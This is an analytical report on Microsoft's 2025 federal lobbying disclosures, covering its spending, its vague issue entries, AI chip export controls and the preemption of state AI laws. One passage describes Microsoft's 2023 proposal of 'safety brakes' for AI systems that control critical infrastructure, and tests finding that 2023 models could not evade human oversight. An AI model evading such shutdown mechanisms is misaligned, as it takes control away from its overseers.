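# Microsoft's 2025 federal lobbying on AI chip exports, preemption of state AI laws and data-center energy

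## What Microsoft's 2025 lobbying reports disclose

Microsoft spent roughly $9.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and the law required it to report every quarter what it lobbied about. It is one of the world's largest sellers of cloud computing, a business that increasingly depends on AI chips, data centers and the electricity to run them. Several federal policy decisions under way that year affected this business. The Commerce Department was revising its export controls, which require companies to get a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad, and with them the list of countries that may buy the most advanced AI chips. Congress and the White House were considering preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to stop states from regulating AI. They were also looking for ways to get power and permits to data centers faster.

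Those quarterly reports are the only account of its lobbying subjects that the law requires Microsoft to give. Its reports for the first half of 2025 do not mention chip export controls, state AI laws or data centers, and its entries on computing and AI for the second half are no more specific. Most of what is known about the company's positions therefore comes from weaker or less direct evidence: its public statements, press reports that rely on unnamed sources, and the work of trade associations on behalf of their members.

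### The law and the form

Every year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews compliance with the 1995 Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), and its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) explains the act's rules. The act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and, over a three-month period, spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. A company with lobbyists on staff must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Both must then file a form called the LD-2 every quarter.

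The filer reports a dollar amount, the lobbyists' names, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and one or more three-letter issue codes, such as TRD for trade or ENV for environment. Each code has a free-text box where the Lobbying Disclosure Act (2 U.S.C. 1604) requires the filer to list the specific issues its lobbyists worked on, including bill numbers and specific executive branch actions "to the maximum extent practicable."

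That last phrase leaves filers a good deal of discretion, and enforcement does little to limit it. For its latest review, GAO sampled 101 quarterly reports and asked the filers for supporting documents. It estimated that filers could document the dollar amount for 94 percent of reports and every issue code for 87 percent. It also published estimates for chambers, agencies and lobbyists' names, but none for the wording of the specific issues. The law does not require GAO to determine whether a report covers all the lobbying. The US attorney's office in Washington, which enforces the act, works mainly from referrals about missing reports, 12,391 of them for filing years 2016 to 2025. A company that files on time but describes its lobbying in general terms seems to run little risk of enforcement.

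### What Microsoft spent

Microsoft's reported lobbying spending for 2025 adds up to about $9.3 million. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks corporate disclosures, reported $2.35 million for the first quarter and $2.57 million for the second. Legis1, a legislative data company, reported $2.02 million for the third. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) gave a rounded $2.4 million for the fourth, compared with $6.5 million for Meta, $4.6 million for Amazon, $3.4 million for Google and $2.7 million for Apple.

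Published totals for the year are higher. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform, puts Microsoft's lobbying spending at $10.1 million in 2025, down 2 percent, which implies about $10.3 million in 2024. Issue One does not explain the extra amount, roughly $0.8 million. According to Legis1, such gaps usually arise because filers amend old reports, publishers group subsidiaries differently, and some tallies count outside firms twice. The 2025 totals for Alphabet also differ, at $16.62 million in Issue One's analysis and $13.10 million in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on Bloomberg's figures, although the two give the same figure for Meta. The quarterly figures are the safest for Microsoft because each comes from a single form.

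Many journalists take yearly totals from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles LDA reports by company and subject. The same dollar can appear on two of these reports. If Microsoft pays a lobbying firm $50,000, the firm reports it as income, and Microsoft should include it in its own expenses. Replying to Bach (2025) in *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on OpenSecrets' data forum, OpenSecrets senior researcher Dan Auble explained that the group merges income and expenses into a single "amount" field but marks which records to count. Filtering on that mark avoids adding the firms' fees to a company total that already contains them. A full-year total is the sum of four quarterly reports. OpenSecrets also standardizes names, as the Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology* noted when the group was still called the Center for Responsive Politics. This helps in tracking Microsoft because outside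 firms have registered it under more than one name.

Even a correct total is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers also choose among three accounting methods. One uses the LDA's definitions. The other two let filers reuse figures compiled for tax purposes, under definitions that cover some state lobbying and appeals to the public that the LDA excludes. Two companies with the same federal operation can therefore report different totals, and news stories rarely mention which method a company used.

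Auble's other point to Bach was that nobody can calculate an accurate dollar amount for any single issue, because filers do not divide their spending among the issues they list. It is easy to do the division anyway. In the second quarter Microsoft spent $2.57 million and used 13 issue codes:

$2,570,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $198,000 per code

Congress.wiki, a site that republishes lobbying data, ranks issues by dividing each filing's amount evenly among its issue codes. But Microsoft listed 38 matters under the computer-industry code and just one under transportation, federal funding for a high-speed rail line in the Pacific Northwest. An even split gives each of the 13 codes $198,000. Dividing the amount by matter instead gives each of the 93 matters about $27,600. Trade, with three matters, then drops from $198,000 to $83,000, and the computer industry rises above $1 million. The form provides no basis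 for choosing between these methods, so neither shows how much Microsoft spent on each issue. The lobbyists' names don't help either, since the same eight people appear under all 13 codes.

### What Microsoft wrote

Conor Magee signed Microsoft's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on July 21. It covers the months when two of the year's disputes over AI policy reached a critical point.

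On trade, Microsoft listed "Digital Trade Policies in Trade Agreements," "U.S.-China Trade Relations" and "Sanctions." Its lobbyists contacted offices including the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export rules, and the National Security Council. The words "export controls" and "chips" do not appear. The entries could cover the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that capped chip sales to a middle tier of countries, but they could equally cover lobbying on data flows and tariffs. Microsoft had used the same three entries in the first quarter, when the rule was new.

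The entries suggest, if anything, that Microsoft was not lobbying on state AI laws. H.R. 1, the large tax and spending bill of 2025, included a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation for part of that quarter. Microsoft listed the bill under taxation, limited the entry to "One Big Beautiful Bill Act tax provisions," and named only the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service as agencies contacted. Under the computer-industry code, it listed a general entry on AI "including Facial Recognition," the CREATE AI Act (a bill to widen researchers' access to AI resources), and funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. It named 25 agencies and executive offices under that code, from the Justice Department to the Postal Service, so the contacts don't indicate what the lobbying was about. Under defense, Microsoft listed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual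 defense policy bill to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures, but described its AI work there as "DoD policy and adoption of AI."

The entry most relevant to data-center energy is "Grid reliability, resilience and digitization." Microsoft listed it under the environment code with eight other entries, most of them about climate policy, such as carbon pricing, direct air capture and the Paris Agreement. Microsoft did not use the separate energy code, and it did not mention data centers or permits.

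The wording changed slightly in the second half of the year. Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* lists the same three trade entries, but under the computer-industry code, "AI Legislation" replaces the CREATE AI Act and the AI Safety Institute. That phrase could cover a moratorium, a federal standard that overrides state law, or any of the other AI bills then before Congress. It appears again under the same code in Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing*, which still lists H.R. 1 only as a tax matter. Legis1's statement about the third quarter that Microsoft "needs federal rules that preempt state patchwork regulation" is the site's own reading of the company's interests, and Microsoft's AI entries contain no such statement.

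Microsoft listed a "SPEED Act" in its reports from the second quarter to the fourth, but the entry is poor evidence of lobbying on data centers. A prominent bill of that name, H.R. 4776, would speed up federal permitting in general, and another filer cited it by number in a fourth-quarter report on Congress.wiki. Microsoft instead cited S. 1894 and H.R. 4059. S. 1894 is the U.S. Congress' *Small Projects Expedited Execution and Delivery Act* (2025), which would let more small transportation projects skip a full environmental review, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. A third SPEED Act, H.R. 3838, deals with defense procurement, as does the FoRGED Act, which is listed next to Microsoft's entry. Microsoft may therefore have meant H.R. 3838 and attached the wrong numbers.

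Microsoft's outside firms used language at least as general. Elevate Government Affairs received $50,000 from the company in the first quarter and reported work on "artificial intelligence issues," broadband mapping, sustainability and high-speed rail, among other topics. Hollier & Associates received $30,000 for tax work. A third firm's $40,000 report, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, listed cloud computing, AI, quantum, procurement, and the coming year's NDAA and appropriations. None of the three firms mentioned chip exports, preemption, data centers or permits. According to Legis1, Microsoft also hired several new firms that quarter, including Michael Best Strategies and Akin Gump, but the new contracts alone don't show what the firms were hired to do.

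Microsoft's outside lobbying operation is still large. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* listed Microsoft, Meta and Google as the top clients among those that paid lobbying firms a total of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Auble's caveat applies to this figure too, because a report that mentions AI among ten subjects counts in full. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 63 lobbyists for Microsoft whose reports mention AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers, second only to the US Chamber of Commerce. Microsoft's in-house team had 13 members, so most of the 63 presumably worked for outside firms.

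### Oracle's report, and two readings of Microsoft's

For the fourth quarter of 2025, Microsoft wrote "AI Legislation" under the computer-industry code. Oracle, which also sells cloud computing and builds data centers, named specific measures under the same code. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for that quarter lists the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling to countries of concern, with both its House and Senate numbers. It also lists the executive order on data-center permits by number.

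| Subject | Nearest wording by Microsoft | Wording by Oracle, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip exports | "U.S.-China Trade Relations"; "Sanctions" (first three quarters) | "GAIN AI Act of 2025" (H.R. 5885, S. 3150); AI and "related export controls" |
| State AI laws | "AI Legislation" (third and fourth quarters) | Not named |
| Power for data centers | "Grid reliability, resilience and digitization" (first two quarters) | "Issues related to power generation for Artificial Intelligence data centers" |
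| Permits for data centers | None | Executive Order 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" |

Timing explains part of the contrast. The GAIN AI Act and the permitting order both date from the second half of 2025, so Microsoft could not have listed them in its first two reports. The Diffusion Rule and the moratorium were at issue in the first half of the year, so it could have listed those.

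Microsoft may have an innocent reason for using broad headings. Large companies carry their lists over from quarter to quarter, and a broad heading saves them from amending the form each time a conversation moves to a new topic. Microsoft's lists show clear signs of being carried over. In 2025 it still reported lobbying on the EU-US Privacy Shield, a data-transfer agreement that the European Union's top court struck down in 2020. In the second quarter it listed the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas of people, under a number from the previous Congress. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 repeats the three trade entries and nine environment entries from a year earlier word for word, and still does not mention the GAIN AI Act, preemption or data centers.

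The less charitable reading is that Microsoft discloses as little as it can on the subjects where it has most at stake. Oracle's form is good evidence that bill numbers and executive orders were "practicable" to list, and Axios found bills on AI chip exports in Meta's fourth-quarter filings too. Habit is also a weaker explanation than it first appears, because someone at Microsoft does edit these lists. In the third quarter the company added bill numbers to the Unsubscribe Act and the SHIELD Act, corrected the number of the NO FAKES Act, and replaced two specific AI entries with "AI Legislation." By mid-2026 it had added the GUARD Act, the App Store Accountability Act and the AI Fraud Accountability Act with their numbers. Microsoft is evidently able to give specifics on child safety, telecommunications and patents, but its entries on trade and on AI law as a whole remain general.

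The edits make the second reading more convincing, at least as a description of how much the public learns. They don't establish a breach of the act, because a company has to name a bill or rule only if its lobbyists worked on it. It is impossible to tell from the reports alone whether Microsoft's lobbyists worked on the Diffusion Rule or the moratorium.

### What fuller reports would still leave out

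The disclosure form has no box for support or opposition. Microsoft listed the Open App Markets Act and the Kids Online Safety Act without indicating whether it wanted either to pass, and Oracle listed the GAIN AI Act without stating its position. Some filers give more detail than a bill number. On one form in the U.S. Senate database, the filer specified the provisions of H.R. 3838 on government procurement of technology, but did not state what it had asked for.

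Much influence also falls outside the definitions. A chief executive who meets the president or a cabinet secretary a few times a year will rarely reach the 20 percent threshold, and so need not be listed as a lobbyist. Executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple and Meta attended a White House dinner on AI strategy in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies can also buy strategic advice from firms not registered to lobby for them, without disclosing the fees.

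The largest gap in these disclosures comes from trade associations, which file under their own names and report their own spending. The US Chamber of Commerce reported $71.2 million for 2025, more than any other organization in Legis1's count. Smaller groups, such as the Data Center Coalition, which represents data-center companies, file the same way. Associations do not have to report which members wanted a given bill or how hard they pushed for it, so an association can lobby on a subject all year for the benefit of a company whose own reports never mention that subject.

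## Chip exports: against the AI Diffusion Rule, for the GAIN AI Act

In 2025, Microsoft opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips US companies could place in many friendly countries, and supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made it harder for chipmakers to sell to China. Its lobbying reports mention neither. There is good evidence of its opposition, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued against the rule in a blog post and in Senate testimony. The evidence that it supported the GAIN AI Act is weaker and comes from news reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources.

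### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published the rule five days before President Biden left office. Earlier controls on AI chips had mainly targeted China, but this rule required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. How easy a license was to get depended on the destination. The rule divided the world into three tiers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

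Tier One was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license once they certified how they would use them. Tier Three was Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, for which Commerce would deny licenses by default. Every other country was in Tier Two, and each had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance," a rating of a chip's computing power, for 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie put that at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Commerce would normally approve licenses up to the cap and deny them beyond it. A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington certain assurances, and each buyer could import about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a license.

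A large US cloud company could avoid the country caps by becoming a "universal validated end user." With that status it could build data centers across Tiers One and Two without a separate license for each shipment, provided it met detailed security standards and kept most of its computing power close to home. The limits appear in the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). For a company with 100,000 identical chips, they work out as follows:

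| Where the chips are | Maximum share | Maximum number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 50,000 |
| All Tier Two countries together | 25% | 25,000 |
| Any one Tier Two country | 7% | 7,000 |

The company would need at least four Tier Two countries to use its full allowance of 25,000. Growth was also tied to growth elsewhere. To add 1,000 chips in a country where it already had 7,000, the company would have to add about 13,300 in other places. (The rule measured processing power, so a newer chip would count for more than an older one.)

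### The argument over the caps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) presented the rule as a way to spread AI through "secure ecosystems" while protecting national security. Its provisions show two more specific worries, one of which was smuggling. If a third country can import unlimited chips, a Chinese buyer can try to get them through an intermediary there. A cap limits how many chips can leak through any one country, and the rule backed the cap with twice-yearly counts of the chips at each facility.

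The other worry was where the largest clusters of chips would end up. Security standards such as guards and audits can stop theft, but they don't change which government controls the territory. The rule required operators to have procedures for preventing the seizure of chips, and it barred them from training the most advanced models outside Tier One without permission. A country that hosts a large share of the world's AI computing gains leverage over Washington and the companies that own the chips, however well those companies run their data centers. This seems to me the best argument for a numerical limit.

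Smith responded to the rule in a Microsoft post on February 27, 2025, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. The post, plainly written for the new administration, praised Vice President Vance's recent speech on AI and presented chip exports as a way to reduce the trade deficit. Smith supported the rule's requirements for secure data centers and its restrictions on use by adversaries, and asked for more money for Commerce to process applications and enforce the controls. He objected to the caps and to Tier Two, which included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He argued that customers in those countries would doubt they could buy enough American computing power in future and would look elsewhere, making the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector."

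On May 8 Smith repeated these requests to the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Winning the AI race*, he also compared AI to telecommunications equipment. Western companies once led that market, but Huawei's products, subsidized by the Chinese government, became the backbone of many countries' networks. He expected "the fastest first mover" to win in AI too, because a country that standardizes on one platform tends to stay with it.

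Smith's comparison with Huawei is reasonable, but Huawei had plenty of equipment to sell, and Smith gave no figures showing that China had AI chips to spare. Tier Two customers could turn to China in large numbers only if it did. His evidence was that China was "starting to offer" developing countries subsidized access to chips, which he called scarce.

Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake in the UAE, one of the countries he named. The company later said it expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion there between 2023 and the end of 2025, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42, the country's state-backed AI company. It planned to spend another $7.9 billion by the end of 2029. The February post called the UAE a friend of America and said Microsoft had "significant datacenter operations" in Tier Two countries. It did not mention the G42 stake, though the May testimony mentioned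 the partnership.

### What happened to the rule

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The announcement came five days after Smith testified, but the timing is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone. The official announcement's file name begins "05.07," so Commerce may well have been drafting it before his testimony.

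The decision gave Microsoft more than it had asked for. Smith had wanted to keep the security standards, but non-enforcement suspended them along with the caps. Older controls still required Microsoft to get licenses to ship chips to the UAE. Licenses granted under Biden had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved shipments of Nvidia's much newer GB300s, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, with what Microsoft described as updated and stringent safeguards. The Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) that President Trump had said the most advanced chips would stay in the United States.

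It is not obvious that the Diffusion Rule would have blocked those shipments. Together the two sets of licenses come to 81,900 A100 equivalents. Taking Microsoft's conversion as a rough measure of processing power, that would have met the 7 percent limit if the company owned at least this much worldwide:

81,900 ÷ 0.07 = 1,170,000 A100 equivalents

A total of that size is plausible for a company spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a year. Microsoft would have needed validated status first, and the rule would then have tied its growth in the UAE to its growth elsewhere. The 50 percent limit would probably not have constrained Microsoft, since Smith had already written that "the solid majority" of its computing power would stay in the United States.

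Commerce had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule without formally repealing it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, concluded that it was. GAO reasoned that a blanket promise of non-enforcement changes companies' obligations, so Commerce had to send the announcement to both houses before it could take effect. GAO also found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. GAO cannot, however, make a department enforce a regulation.

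Commerce had already tried once to replace the Diffusion Rule, sending a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawing it on March 13. The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The withdrawn draft would still have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), so the Trump administration had evidently not given up on worldwide controls. Soon after the inauguration, the law firm Gibson Dunn had predicted in a note to clients, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), that the policy concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would also motivate Trump's officials.

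### How the GAIN AI Act would work

The GAIN AI Act deals with chip sales to China and other "countries of concern." Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on November 6 with Warren and four other senators. It covers data-center chips that exceed any of several processing-power thresholds, as well as chips with less processing power but very fast memory or connections.

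A chipmaker that wants a license to sell such chips to a country of concern, or to a company based in one, must first offer them to US buyers through a public notice and give them at least 15 business days to respond. Any who request some or all of the chips and take real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days get priority over the foreign customer. The chipmaker must also certify that it has no backlog of US orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it can't foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months, and that it isn't giving foreign buyers better terms. If it can't certify all three, Commerce must deny the license.

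The backlog test makes the bill much stricter than a right of first refusal. While demand exceeds supply, unfilled US orders would be enough to block a sale to China, even if no US customer wanted the particular chips being sold.

The bill would also benefit cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips without certain licenses to any country that is not a country of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would need to meet security standards, pass annual audits or attestations, limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10 percent, and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. Smith had requested something close to this in February. The bill keeps the Diffusion Rule's 50 percent limit, which Microsoft said it already met, but not its 25 and 7 percent limits. The company with 100,000 chips could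 place 50,000 of them in the UAE, compared with 7,000 under the Diffusion Rule.

The exemption's value depends on which sections of the export regulations it covers. The Senate bill waives license requirements under sections 742.4 and 744.23, while the House bill waives those under 742.6 and 744.23. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement is in 742.6, so, read literally, only the House version would free trusted companies from it.

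Another clause exempts chips made "exclusively for internal use" from the first-refusal process. Microsoft designs some of its own AI chips, so the exemption would protect it too.

### Supporters and opponents

Microsoft "publicly came out in favor of the legislation," according to a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story, carried in BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) also lists the company as a supporter. Both accounts are secondhand, and they show which side Microsoft took but not why, or whether it wanted changes to the text. The evidence on Amazon is weaker. The Journal's unnamed sources said that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately expressed support to the Senate. The AI developer Anthropic also backed the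 bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position by mid-November, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association opposed the GAIN AI Act. In a September 5 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) argued that the bill's requirements were unnecessary to secure enough chips for the United States and might lead foreign customers to see US suppliers as unreliable. Two think tanks agreed with much of this. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even older chips and would "resurrect key features" of the Diffusion Rule. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommended instead protecting America's lead through clean energy for computing, engineering talent and innovation.

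Supporters disputed the claim about supply. Warren, in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, cited long wait times and said that small businesses and startups should not have to queue "behind China's tech giants." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told Senate leaders that the measure was pragmatic and pro-innovation. MacKenzie, in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, reported that in the fall national security experts, including former officials, also urged Congress to pass it.

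The industry's argument about supply is its weakest. If there are enough chips for everyone, chipmakers can fairly easily certify that they have no backlog, and if they can't, sales to China compete with sales to Americans. The argument about reliability is stronger, because a buyer who might lose an order to an American at the last minute has good reason to find another supplier. But the bill applies only to countries of concern, which the US government already treats as risky customers for these chips.

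CSIS's comparison with the Diffusion Rule is only partly right. Both measures require US cloud companies to keep half their computing power in the United States, a requirement Microsoft could accept, but the Diffusion Rule had no right of first refusal.

### The bill's defeat

Banks and Warren tried to pass the measure through the NDAA, the annual defense bill. By late September, White House AI adviser David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it, according to *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a note by Akin, one of the firms Microsoft hired that year. The Senate kept the measure and passed the defense bill 77 to 20 on October 9, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version omitted it, so negotiators had to decide whether the final bill would include it.

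In November, White House officials pressed members of Congress to reject the measure, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Lawmakers had left it out by December 3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was at the Capitol that day, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited the result to the company's lobbying.

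Banks was still promoting the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). A month later he introduced another chip-export bill with Warren and others, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

### Security or commerce

Looser rules for allies and tighter ones for China can form a coherent security policy, in which the United States supplies its friends before China does and keeps the best chips from China. Microsoft's record gives some support for reading its lobbying this way. Smith endorsed controls on adversaries months before the GAIN AI Act came under active debate, and he asked for stronger enforcement. Microsoft had also proposed licensed data centers and customer checks in 2023, so its interest in security standards predates its 2025 lobbying.

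The same positions would also suit a company that wants more chips and more places to put them. Ending the caps would open Tier Two markets to Microsoft. First refusal would put cloud companies ahead of Chinese buyers for scarce chips, and Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* attributed that motive to them. The security standards would also help Microsoft commercially, because they are less of a burden to a company that already meets them than to a smaller competitor. Microsoft boasted of being one of the few companies to get UAE licenses under Biden, and credited its work on meeting the conditions.

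The commercial explanation accounts for more of the details. A policy based on security alone would have less reason to allow sales to China once American buyers had enough chips, or to drop the limits on computing power in the Gulf. Supporting the bill put Microsoft publicly at odds with Nvidia, a supplier it depends on. But Microsoft risked that relationship for a possible business gain, so the risk is weak evidence of a security motive.

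The same defense bill also limits US investment in Chinese technology, in a section called the COINS Act, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. Microsoft's position on these limits would be a better test of its motives, because they would bring it no extra chips or customers and might restrict its own business in China. Support for strong limits would therefore be good evidence of a security motive, and an effort to weaken them would be evidence against one. The available documents reveal little about which side Microsoft took. Smith's post and testimony take no position on investment in China, but both date from months before the final negotiations, and Microsoft's second-quarter lobbying report discusses the defense bill only in general terms.

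## Preemption of state AI laws, and what Microsoft asked for in 2023

In 2023 Microsoft asked Congress to require federal licenses for the most powerful AI models. Two years later, Smith told a Senate committee that requiring developers to get approval in advance would slow innovation. Within days, House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Microsoft apparently took no public position on the proposal, but the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists were pressing for it on the company's behalf.

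### The licensing plan of 2023

Microsoft published its plan in a white paper, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), on May 25, 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The paper divided AI into applications, models and data centers, and proposed different rules for each. Applications mostly needed no new law, because existing laws still apply when a company uses AI. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when it approves mortgages may not do so with AI either. "Highly capable" models, a small group at the frontier, would need a license, and so would the data centers that ran them. A new federal agency would oversee the system.

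The agency would first have to decide which models to cover. Smith suggested starting with a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, and moving quickly to one based on capabilities. The developer of a covered model would notify the agency before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test it before releasing it. Monitoring would continue after release.

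Smith proposed enforcing these rules through data centers. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and developers of the most powerful models could use only licensed facilities. Smith also borrowed the "know your customer" rule from banking, which requires banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Data-center operators would check who was using powerful models for sensitive purposes, and might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. This would make it hard for an unlicensed developer to train a frontier model unnoticed.

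AI systems that control power grids, water supplies or traffic would also need "safety brakes." Developers would have to build in a way to shut these systems down, and operators would have to test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centers, so that the data center's operator could step in if the built-in shutdown failed. Smith anticipated the objection that an AI system more capable than people might get around the brakes. He replied that outside testers had found GPT-4 and Claude unable to evade human oversight. This evidence covered only 2023 models, and he accepted that testing would have to continue.

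Smith made the same case in person. At the launch, he said, "We would benefit from a new agency here in the United States," according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* In September he endorsed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that included licensing by an independent oversight body. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), called the risks of frontier models too important to address "through self-regulation alone." According to KUOW's *I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig*, he told the senators to think of Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane until the government certifies it as safe. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023) quoted him comparing an AI license to a driver's license, saying a developer could not release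 a model or an application without first passing "through that gate."

Microsoft's 2023 proposals already included export controls. In the white paper, Microsoft made compliance with them a possible condition of a data-center license, and Smith called in his testimony for "a new generation of export controls" to keep frontier models from adversaries. Microsoft did not ask Congress to override state law in either the white paper's licensing proposals or the testimony. Smith mentioned the states in his testimony chiefly as users of AI, praising three governors for adopting it. His favorite example of good safety regulation, the elevator brake, became standard through city building codes.

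Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that critics worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry was reasonable because Microsoft would have operated licensed data centers and supplied developers who were required to use such facilities. Smith wrote that developers could choose from several vendors or build their own licensed facilities, but the cost of qualifying would be a greater burden for a small company than for Microsoft.

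### The moratorium, the defense bill and the executive order

Congress did not create a licensing system, and state legislatures moved ahead with their own rules. By the end of March 2025, they were considering more than 781 AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to H.R. 1, the tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology, and it created no federal rules to replace the ones it would have suspended. The House passed the bill on May 22.

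The Senate was using a budget procedure that excludes provisions without a real effect on federal finances, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A late compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years, but the deal collapsed, and on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because supporters had little reason to vote for the measure once it was clearly going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

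Republican leaders tried again in November. With President Trump's public support, they looked for a way to add preemption to the defense bill, but negotiators left out both preemption and the GAIN AI Act.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list risked losing some broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on matters such as child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so preemption still needed an act of Congress or a series of court victories.

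### What Microsoft said in 2025

Microsoft had an early chance to ask for preemption in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 8,755. Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) reported that OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal framework that would override state AI laws, and that Google asked for a national framework that would do the same. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported similar requests from IBM and from TechNet, an industry group that wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier models "until national standards are adopted."

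Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft's own filing asked for preemption. Axios saw a summary of the filing and listed requests on infrastructure, training, data, fraud and cybersecurity, along with support for the federal standards agency NIST, but nothing on state law. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, written after the government released the comments, reported that Uber and JPMorgan Chase asked for preemption but reported no such request from Microsoft. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Big Tech Calls for National AI Regulation* named Microsoft among the companies pushing for preemption, but its list of links to the submissions includes none from Microsoft. Axios and PYMNTS are the better evidence because both describe what was in the filing. Preemption was evidently not one of Microsoft's main requests, though short summaries can miss a passing remark.

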